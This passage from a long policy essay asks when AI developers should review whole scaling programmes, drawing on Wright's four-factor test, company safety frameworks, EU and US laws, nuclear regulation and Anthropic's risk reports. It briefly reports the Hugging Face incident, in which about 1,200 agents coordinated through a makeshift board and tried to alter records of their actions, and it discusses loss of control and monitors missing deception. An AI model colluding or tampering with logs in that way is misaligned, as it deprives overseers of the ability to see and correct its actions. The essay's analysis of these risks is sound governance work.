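By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind. METR found that nine addressed how often to test models, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. It also found that companies typically test before deployment, during training and after deployment.

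These counts show whether a policy mentions a subject, but not how firmly it commits the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the same twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and organise decisions about them. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have scored much higher without any new science.

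Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had already identified. Their assessments start from a list of known dangers, so a new kind of danger would not trigger one. Many policies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. An outsider could not tell when such a company was obliged to act. OpenAI's September guidelines are clearer about who has the final say, since they name the people with a veto.

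The scores should be read with some caution. SaferAI marked what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. It took its criteria from the risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues. Campos and Papadatos also helped write the review, so the scores partly measure how far companies agree with the reviewers. The reviewers also point out that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's safety cases, so they do not show how either company would score now.

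### Notice before training in Europe

GovAI points out that voluntary frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Of these laws, the EU's AI Act can apply earliest in a model's life. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that a model will pass it. The Act's preamble explains that companies plan training and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before a run ends that it will pass the threshold.

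A company might therefore have to notify the Commission of a large model before training starts, but the notice need not contain a risk assessment. The duty to assess risks is separate, and covers those from developing the model as well as from selling and using it.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories carry out relatively light evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance, such as dates, amounts of computing power or stages of development. They must then complete a full assessment before putting the model on the European market. They also agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. These duties do not cover the planning stage, because the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run.

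As METR notes, the Code requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest level reached so far, and explain their assumptions. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a forecast of a later stage. It is still much less than Wright required in 1973, because a company can give a date for the next level of risk without comparing its plan with any alternative. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

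### American laws that start near release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer can come under the law during a training run. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework. They must explain how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use.

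The first review that the law clearly ties to a decision thus comes before release or extensive internal use, whichever is earlier. A company can promise to start sooner, but breaking that promise could lead to a fine. SaferAI notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a breach. The law makes existing promises more reliable but may discourage new ones, because a company that writes that assessments "may take place" during development, as OpenAI did, runs less risk of a fine than one that promises them by a certain date.

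New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so it does not require assessment much earlier than California's law does.

California came close to adopting an earlier start in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training any model above a certain size and cost. They would then have had to assess the finished model before using or releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether people would use a model in risky settings.

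His objection applies to most rules that take effect before training, since they have to use size as a rough guide to danger. The law California adopted a year later still uses size to decide which developers it covers, but it mainly requires them to be open about whatever precautions they choose.

The federal government briefly asked for information even earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their ongoing and planned work on very large models, along with the results of safety tests. In 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, covering work that companies planned to begin within six months. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The reports would have given officials advance notice of some later stages, but not the power to demand a different plan.

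### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may soon consider whether a developer can be at fault for what it does before release. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to Asianet Newsable, the state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing AI models without the necessary safeguards. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of having a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

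These are allegations, and OpenAI's own accounts of its pauses and new safeguards are more favourable. But it matters that the state's complaint is partly about development, since the Hugging Face attack took place during a test.

If the state won on that point, other developers would have a strong reason to check their safeguards before training or testing a dangerous model, and to keep a record of those checks. They probably could not work out from the ruling exactly when to begin. Courts that decide liability usually look back at what a company should have known at the time, whereas Wright's test was meant to let an agency determine in advance when its review was due. Lawsuits also tend to follow harm, and the harm here was small compared with what people fear from later models.

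The table lists the starting points in these policies and laws, including three American measures that were not in force at the end of 2026. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe their frameworks as of December 2025.

| Actor or law | First required assessment | Does it cover later stages? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months; extra analysis on releasing a much more capable model, or within 30 days of finding a much riskier one in internal use | Very little; one threshold measures the pace of progress across models |
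| OpenAI | Under its September guidelines, a safety case before a frontier RL run starts or continues; then reviews before internal and external deployment | No |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, then a safety case before release or some large-scale internal use if a model reaches a critical level | No, though it defines dangerous levels in advance |
| Meta | Assessment of a model against set risk levels | No |
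| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice once a company knows a model will pass the size threshold; light evaluations during development; full assessment before sale | Partly; signatories estimate when they will pass the next risk level |
| California's SB 53 | Review before release or extensive internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | No |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Safety protocol before training; assessment before use or release | No |
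| US executive order of 2023, rescinded | Reports on planned and ongoing training, with the results of safety tests | Partly; notice of plans, but no assessment of them |

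## What does the four-factor test say about frontier scaling?

Wright wrote his four factors for US federal agencies, and they do not bind private companies. No court or published study is known to have applied them to AI, so the application below is this reference's own. It uses the factors only to reason about when a developer's series of models needs to be reviewed as a whole. OpenAI is the main example because it has a long public record and has given a date for its next stage.

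The factor about commercial prospects needs some adapting for AI. Wright asked whether the breeder would become commercially feasible, since electricity companies would not build reactors that lost money. But a system that automates AI research could change a great deal without being sold, because its developer can use it privately. The better question for AI is how likely a developer is to rely on the later stage, and how soon.

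### Mid-2020: GPT-3 and a trend line

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their scaling laws. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3's error was close to what the scaling laws predicted. It could translate, do simple arithmetic and write short news articles that people could barely distinguish from those written by humans.

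With what people knew that summer, they could fairly safely forecast that a larger model would have a lower error. Forecasting what that model would be worth was much harder, because OpenAI had only just begun to offer GPT-3 to selected customers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI aimed for AI that would outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it gave no date, and GPT-3 showed no sign of being able to do research.

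The GPT-3 paper discussed disinformation, phishing, bias and energy use. The year before, OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages to watch for misuse. All of this concerned models that produced text on request. Knowledge of AI systems that act on their own for hours was almost entirely theoretical.

Commitments were still small. One outside estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at less than $5 million, although Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. As for severity, some philosophers and computer scientists had warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but nobody could show that models like GPT-3 would lead to it.

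Wright did not want impact statements "modeled upon the works of Jules Verne or H. G. Wells", and a full review of OpenAI's programme in 2020 would probably have been that speculative. He advised programmes at that stage to write down their reasons for waiting. OpenAI's main reason would have been the lack of information.

### March 2023: customers and competitors

Language models were already in commercial use when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, but automated AI research still had no date. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch. Reuters had reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4.

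Commitments had grown too. In January Microsoft had announced a further investment, reported to be $10 billion. Competition also made it harder to change course, because a company that slowed down could now lose customers to a rival.

Information had improved, but mostly about GPT-4 itself. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested an early version and found that it could not effectively copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the release might intensify the race between developers. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months, or publicising the model less, would reduce the effect. The question concerned the direction of the whole field, but OpenAI asked it only about the timing of one release.

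Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked developers to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training future systems might "at some point" be important, and said that point had come.

Whether they were right about a review is a close call. Likelihood and commitments favoured starting one, but information about autonomous agents was still poor, and Amodei's later argument that nobody could have used a slowdown well in 2023 has some force here. A review is a much smaller step than a slowdown, though. OpenAI could have written a short statement comparing ever more general models with narrower tools and listing what it would need to know before it let agents work unsupervised. Such a statement was probably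 due, though only just, because Microsoft's new investment was about to limit the choice.

### December 2026: how near is automated research?

Existing models have passed any commercial test, and Anthropic alone has sales running at about $68 billion a year. The uncertain part of the programme is now the automated researcher that OpenAI plans to have in March 2028.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that this stage is near. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν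 κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, with people supervising only at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but only a very large rating error could account for the whole rise. They also report some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, shortly after OpenAI's target.

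OpenAI reported similar progress in November. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

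If agents were speeding up research as much as these figures suggest, models should be improving faster, but so far the evidence for that is weak. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's estimate that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI has measured 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so such a small gap is not strong evidence of faster progress. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of progress that it can attribute to AI, although METR's estimate for well-specified tasks is more dramatic.

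Forecasters outside the companies mostly expect general AI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026, and their median date was 2050. That date assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, and AI counts as general only if it outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate most AI research and still fail that test in law or teaching. The forecast is therefore good evidence that AI will not take over all office work soon, but it does not show that OpenAI's target is unrealistic.

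### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

An automated researcher would matter most if it helped build a better one, which then did the same. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one company's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Four things could still hold progress back: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs take months.

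Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the question into a formula. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power, and find that it does so if

(return to research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of efficiency on ability) > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms become more efficient with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this term at 1. For the effect of efficiency on ability they use 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. The remaining term, x, is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point:

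1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. To estimate the actual figure, the researchers compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers have said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The researchers think even fourfold is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

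That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research, which is hard to measure. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values fit the formula, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 percent, and the 9 percent estimate is within that range. The 9 percent estimate is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not crossed the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Under the estimates they cite, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else limited it.

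Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, in which growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date. This would require the time between one AI system and its successor to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is difficult while a training run lasts three months or more. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at any fixed date, so his result does not rule out changes too fast for institutions to follow.

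Probability estimates vary accordingly. In a 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Substantial automation of AI research by 2028 looks likely enough to plan for, but a self-sustaining acceleration by then looks possible but unproven. Wright's experience with the breeder is a reason not to rely much on the sponsors' confidence, and also not to let OpenAI call the automated researcher too speculative to assess while it publishes a target date for building one.

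### Who has the information, and who depends on the agents?

An assessor in 2026 has far more evidence than one in 2023, including records of real incidents and measurements of how agents perform in research, but forecasts of a later model's abilities are still limited. Companies already have, or could easily collect, some of the information that outsiders lack. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

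Wright could take most of his evidence from the Atomic Energy Commission's own documents. A developer that has figures like these cannot fairly cite outsiders' ignorance as a reason to delay its own review.

The financial commitments are now very large, though a company can redirect most of its machines to other AI work. Dependence on coding agents is a newer kind of commitment. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. These choices were hypothetical, so the figures are uncertain, but use is also rising. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September.

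This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, happening inside a company. OpenAI could still return to doing most of the work by hand. But Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. A research team can easily cancel its subscription to an agent, but could then need years to rebuild its skills.

### How severe would the effects be?

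Wright's last factor is how severe the effects would be *if* the technology succeeded. An argument that automated AI research will not happen soon therefore bears on likelihood, not severity.

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. The first is that AI abilities could grow faster than society can respond. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. The second is that people could lose control of the research. A misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successor, and fewer people would be in a position to notice. They cite the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of their actions. The third is that a company or government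 could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this.

Other insiders agree that the stakes are high. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the request depends partly on the claim that companies are close to full automation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

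These are judgements, and developers may gain from making their products sound powerful. OpenAI's finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities is somewhat better evidence, because it made the company's own work slower and more expensive. But it concerns an existing danger and is only weak evidence about a later loss of control.

Sceptics raise different objections. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, some observers think that AI developers who use AI in their research are merely continuing what programmers have long done with ordinary software. This is mostly a claim about likelihood. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute severity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even very capable AI would take decades to transform society, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that people can keep control by ordinary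 means. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but lag behind in messier work.

Chan and colleagues accept much of this. They note that AI might become superhuman in only a few fields, that new technology would still need experiments, supply chains and permits, and that AI could also speed up safety research. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect unemployment or economic upheaval to arrive gradually, but it is less reassuring about systems that an AI company already uses internally, or a stolen model that an attacker can use at once. The possible harm is therefore severe enough for Wright's purposes even if the sceptics are right about most of the economy. The benefits, including earlier medical cures, could also be very large, and a review would have to give them proper weight.

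### Can one factor outweigh another?

Wright never had to trade one factor against another, but for AI they have often conflicted:

| Factor | Mid-2020 | March 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and nearness | Larger models likely; automated research undated | Commercial use established; automated research undated | Target 15 months away; much automation likely, self-sustaining progress unproven |
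| Information | Misuse and bias of text generators | Good tests of one model; little on agents | Incidents and research data, much of it private |
| Commitments | $1 billion and one supercomputer | Many billions, with rivals arriving | Hundreds of billions, and growing reliance on agents |
| Severity | Theoretical | Widely feared; little direct evidence | Feared by many insiders; small early incidents |
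| Result | Wait, and record why | A brief statement, narrowly | Start now, in outline |

Severity can make up for low likelihood. A one-in-ten chance of 100 units of harm is as bad on average as a one-in-two chance of 20 units. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near often still give it a probability of a few percent, which would be far too high to ignore if it were the probability of a serious reactor accident.

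Severity cannot make up for missing information in the same way, because being more worried about a system does not give a reviewer any information about it. A gap is a reason to wait when the possible harm is small, but when the possible harm is severe, the reviewer should describe the gap and say what evidence would fill it, as Wright wanted agencies to do with unknown effects.

Large commitments are a poor reason for a review if there is nothing serious to look for, and they can also mean that a review would come too late, as with the Appalachian highways. They strengthen the case for a review most just before a developer makes them. This is why a review was narrowly justified in 2023 even though little was known about agents, and why the capacity OpenAI must order for 2028 matters more than what it has already spent.

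### Start now or wait?

The main reason to assess the whole programme now is that people can still change it. OpenAI has named and dated the next stage but has not specified it, so a review could still influence what the company builds. People still set its research priorities and can check most of the work. Once an automated researcher is producing results faster than staff can read them, the same review would be harder and have less effect. A review now would also cost little compared with the programme, and would not by itself stop any work.

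The case for waiting is stronger than developers' usual complaint that early assessment is speculative. OpenAI has not said what would count as an automated researcher, so reviewers might assess a system they had only imagined. The measurements are also improving quickly. Another six months of data might show whether each gain in ability makes research 15 percent more productive, which would do more to settle the disagreement than more scenarios would. A poor early review could also do harm. If it found no serious problem because it knew too little, the developer could cite it for years as proof that the programme had been assessed.

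That last objection, the hardest to answer, would justify waiting if the developer published the missing measurements and committed in advance to a figure that would trigger the review. No developer has done both, so outsiders could not tell when the waiting should end. On balance, the factors favour starting the review now. It should extend as far as the automated researcher, with much less detail about the later models.

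### Where the comparison with a reactor fails

The Atomic Energy Commission had no domestic competitor, so the United States would get a breeder reactor only if the Commission's programme succeeded. AI has several developers. If five companies each had a one-in-five chance of automating AI research by 2028, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about two in three. The companies use similar methods, so their chances are not independent, but a review of one company still understates how likely the technology is to arrive and overstates how much that company can prevent.

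The Commission was also a public body that spent public money and had a duty to inform Congress. A private developer has trade secrets and answers mainly to its investors. Such a company can use Wright's test to decide when a review would be useful, but the agency's reason for owing the public a review does not automatically apply to the company. Someone would have to argue that imposing a severe risk on other people creates a similar duty. That seems reasonable, but it is a different argument from Wright's.

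Time is a more practical problem. After the ruling, the Commission took 18 months to produce its proposed final statement. A review of OpenAI's programme that started in December 2026 and took as long would appear in June 2028, three months after the automated researcher was due. Breeder reactors also had a feedback loop, since each could produce the fuel for another, but each cycle took about ten years. OpenAI's last two Astra releases were less than three months apart. An AI review would have to be much shorter than the Commission's and start when less was known.

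A breeder reactor also had one main use, so the Commission could multiply the effects of one plant by the number of plants, and its critics could check the calculation. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, many of which its developer has never thought of. Automated AI research is easier to assess than AI in general, because one company uses the system for one purpose and can record what it does. But the effects of the resulting products outside the company are no easier to predict.

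Finally, radioactive waste can be measured in cubic feet, but nobody has a unit for loss of control. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree a hundredfold about the chance of catastrophe. A review could instead measure things that affect the danger, such as the share of AI-written research that a person checks, how long staff take to notice a misbehaving agent, and how many people still understand the training process well enough to repair it. These measurements would not add up to a total risk, but outsiders could dispute them with evidence, as the breeder's critics disputed the forecasts of electricity demand.

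## How could a programme-level review be kept current?

Forecasts about a series of AI models go out of date within months, because models turn out better or worse than expected and developers change their plans. A programme-level review therefore has to be short enough to repeat often, and its writers should decide in advance which findings would make them reopen it early. Regulators of dams and reactors have long dealt with the same problem, though their assessments go out of date more slowly. Anthropic publishes two kinds of document that come fairly close to such a review.

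### What the review would contain

The review would first set out what the developer plans to build at each stage, what it will use each system for and how firm those plans are. It would give the expected capabilities as ranges. It would then compare the plan with alternatives, including a slower version, a smaller one and a narrower system, and count the benefits each would give up as well as the risks it would avoid.

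The review would then list the commitments due before the next review, such as contracts for computing power or a decision to let a new model work on its successor. These are the choices the reviewers can still affect. The review would also list unanswered questions and the evidence that would help answer them.

The last part would be the findings that force a revision. Campos and colleagues would have developers set danger levels before training. Those levels could serve here too, so that a model reaching one would also reopen the plan for later models.

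Numerical triggers will miss dangers that nobody has listed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Developers had worried about dangerous knowledge that models acquire in training, but these models can also acquire it from what a user supplies. A discovery like that should reopen the review, whatever the test scores are.

### A one-page example

The page below illustrates how a review of OpenAI's automated researcher programme might look in December 2026. OpenAI did not write or endorse it. The target date and the October results come from OpenAI, but the ranges, triggers and decision are invented.

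| Part of the review | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned stages | Research intern, in use; further models, number and dates unpublished; automated researcher, March 2028; full self-improvement in outline only |
| Expected by March 2027 | Agents complete 50–75% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone (46% in October) and 40–65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) |
| Expected by March 2028 | Anything from a better assistant that needs weekly direction to a system that does most research unaided |
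| Alternatives | The same goal a year later; a smaller model; agents that run experiments but do not choose them; a system used only for safety research |
| Commitments before the next review | Computing capacity for 2028; use of the next model in research on its successor |
| Unknowns | What will count as an automated researcher; whether AI progress is close to sustaining itself; how often monitors miss deliberate deception |
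| Findings that reopen the review | Results above either range; progress at twice the previous year's rate; people checking less than half of AI-written research code; an agent breaking into outside systems; a serious danger not listed here |
| Decision | Continue, but sign contracts for 2028 capacity only with short notice periods; define the automated researcher |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 |

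The ranges for March 2027 extend the trend between March and October 2026 in a straight line, which gives about 62 and 51 percent, and allow roughly a dozen points either way. The method is crude, but anyone could check the ranges in March. The decision is also modest, since it lets the work continue while making it easier to change course later. That is probably the most a review could justify when OpenAI has not yet specified the system.

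### Tiering and supplements

US agencies review large programmes by tiering. They first write a broad statement on the whole programme, then a narrower one for each project that relies on the broad statement and adds only what is new. For the breeder, a programme statement could cover the country's total plutonium and radioactive waste, and the Clinch River statement could cover the site. Similarly, a programme-level review could cover whether to build an automated researcher and on what terms, and OpenAI's safety case for a training run could then cover that run.

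The writers at each level may leave the hard questions to the other level, as the Atomic Energy Commission was starting to do with its statements on single plants. A programme-level review should therefore name, for each question it postpones, the later review that has to answer it.

When a plan changes substantially, or important new information arrives, an agency writes a supplement to its earlier statement. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a dam, the Supreme Court held that an agency need not do this for every new piece of information, because it would then never reach a decision. But while the agency still has something to decide, it must seriously consider whether the information significantly changes its earlier assessment. Published ranges would make this easier to judge for AI, because only a result outside the range would need attention before the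 next scheduled review.

A US agency may rely on a programme review for five years, which would be far too long for AI. In December 2026, a five-year-old review would date from almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

### Safety reports that grow with the reactor

Nuclear regulators ask for safety evidence in phases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a two-step procedure for most US reactors now running. A company submitted a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit, then a final report to get an operating licence. The Commission also required operators to update the final report at least every two years. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to its inspectors describes safety cases for each major stage, from early design to decommissioning. British operators also carry out a thorough review about every ten years.

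The American rules on unfinished research are especially relevant to AI. A company could get a construction permit before it had settled every safety question, but it had to identify the features that still needed research and describe a programme to resolve the questions. The regulator also needed reasonable assurance that the company would have the answers by the time it finished building. An AI developer could likewise give each of its unknowns a research plan and a date by which it needs the answer.

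An early breeder reactor project showed the weakness of phased approval. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building the Fermi reactor near Detroit while important safety questions were still open. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the full safety finding could wait for the operating licence. Justice William Douglas objected that by then, with millions invested, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Wright made much the same argument twelve years later. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

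Phased reports therefore work only if the regulator can in practice refuse the next phase. They also suit AI less well than reactors in one respect. A reactor's final report describes roughly the same machine as its preliminary report, but an AI developer may replace its design for the model after next before anyone has finished assessing that design.

### What AI safety cases leave out

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in older industries, where engineers start the argument when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. It finds that most of the AI literature uses safety cases to justify releasing a finished model, usually by arguing that tests found nothing dangerous. But an aircraft is safe because its makers took precautions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash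 are only part of the evidence.

They also object to separate safety cases for separate phases, such as pre-training, because decisions in one phase affect the risks in the others. Under their approach, managers would consider the dangers of a new design before developing it. For example, a design might perform better but make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Whether to develop such a design is close to a programme-level question. OpenAI's safety cases for RL training partly meet this objection because they come before the run, but they cover only one phase.

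The comparison shows that AI developers use the name of a method but little of its content. It doesn't show that the full method would work for AI, where engineers understand far less about why a system behaves as it does. A long argument that covers a system's whole life also takes a lot of work to rewrite.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose automating part of the work of keeping a safety case current, using methods from the self-driving car industry. A developer would link claims in the safety case to measurements, and software would flag a claim when its measurement left the acceptable range. People would then have to repair the argument or stop relying on it. The researchers demonstrated this on a safety case template about hacking ability. The method should work better for claims about test scores or monitoring than for a claim that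 a whole line of development is wise, because no single measurement supports such a claim.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for the company's safety work. As of May 2026, the furthest goal was about fourteen months ahead: the company hoped to have strengthened security across its systems by July 2027. Other goals were due by January 2027, including keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft.

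Anthropic logs and explains its changes to the roadmap. In May it postponed the first phase of some experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September to free people for more urgent security work. It also decided not to set a new goal on data retention, because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Both explanations are reasonable, but the changes show how easily a company can move its own deadlines. GovAI points out that Anthropic describes the goals as "no hard commitments".

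The roadmap's one forecast about a later stage was that Anthropic's systems might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, by which time the company expected to have met most of its goals. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had already met its threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The goals due in January were still seven weeks away, and the broad security goal was almost eight months away. A developer that linked such goals to its forecasts of capability would have had to bring the goals forward or slow down.

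The day before, Anthropic had published a system card (a report on one model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic has therefore shown that a developer can make a finding about its whole series of models before any one model justifies it.

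### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The second covered models up to 15 July, so it left out Claude Opus 5, which the company released soon afterwards. Under its policy, Anthropic must explain in these reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks and how it will keep monitoring them. It does not have to describe the models it plans to build or compare its plan with a slower one.

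Anthropic has used its risk reports to correct earlier judgements. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). It also disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the August report downgraded the safety verdict Anthropic had given itself in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because they contain alarming information that the company did not have to publish.

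Anthropic's staff write the reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public purpose, can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers impose similar risks anyway, the trust and the board must both approve the report. At least 200 employees see an unredacted copy.

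In spring 2026 METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, relying mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The most sceptical answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this answer cannot distinguish a negligible risk from a 49 percent one. Five employees had initially given less sceptical answers, and Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk.

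METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had already used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a field of research. That conclusion was probably right, but this kind of evidence arrives after the decision to release a model. The review also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

METR had better access for its second check and reached a less reassuring result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its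 best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the gain. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, 88 days after judging that it had not.

### Can a review keep up?

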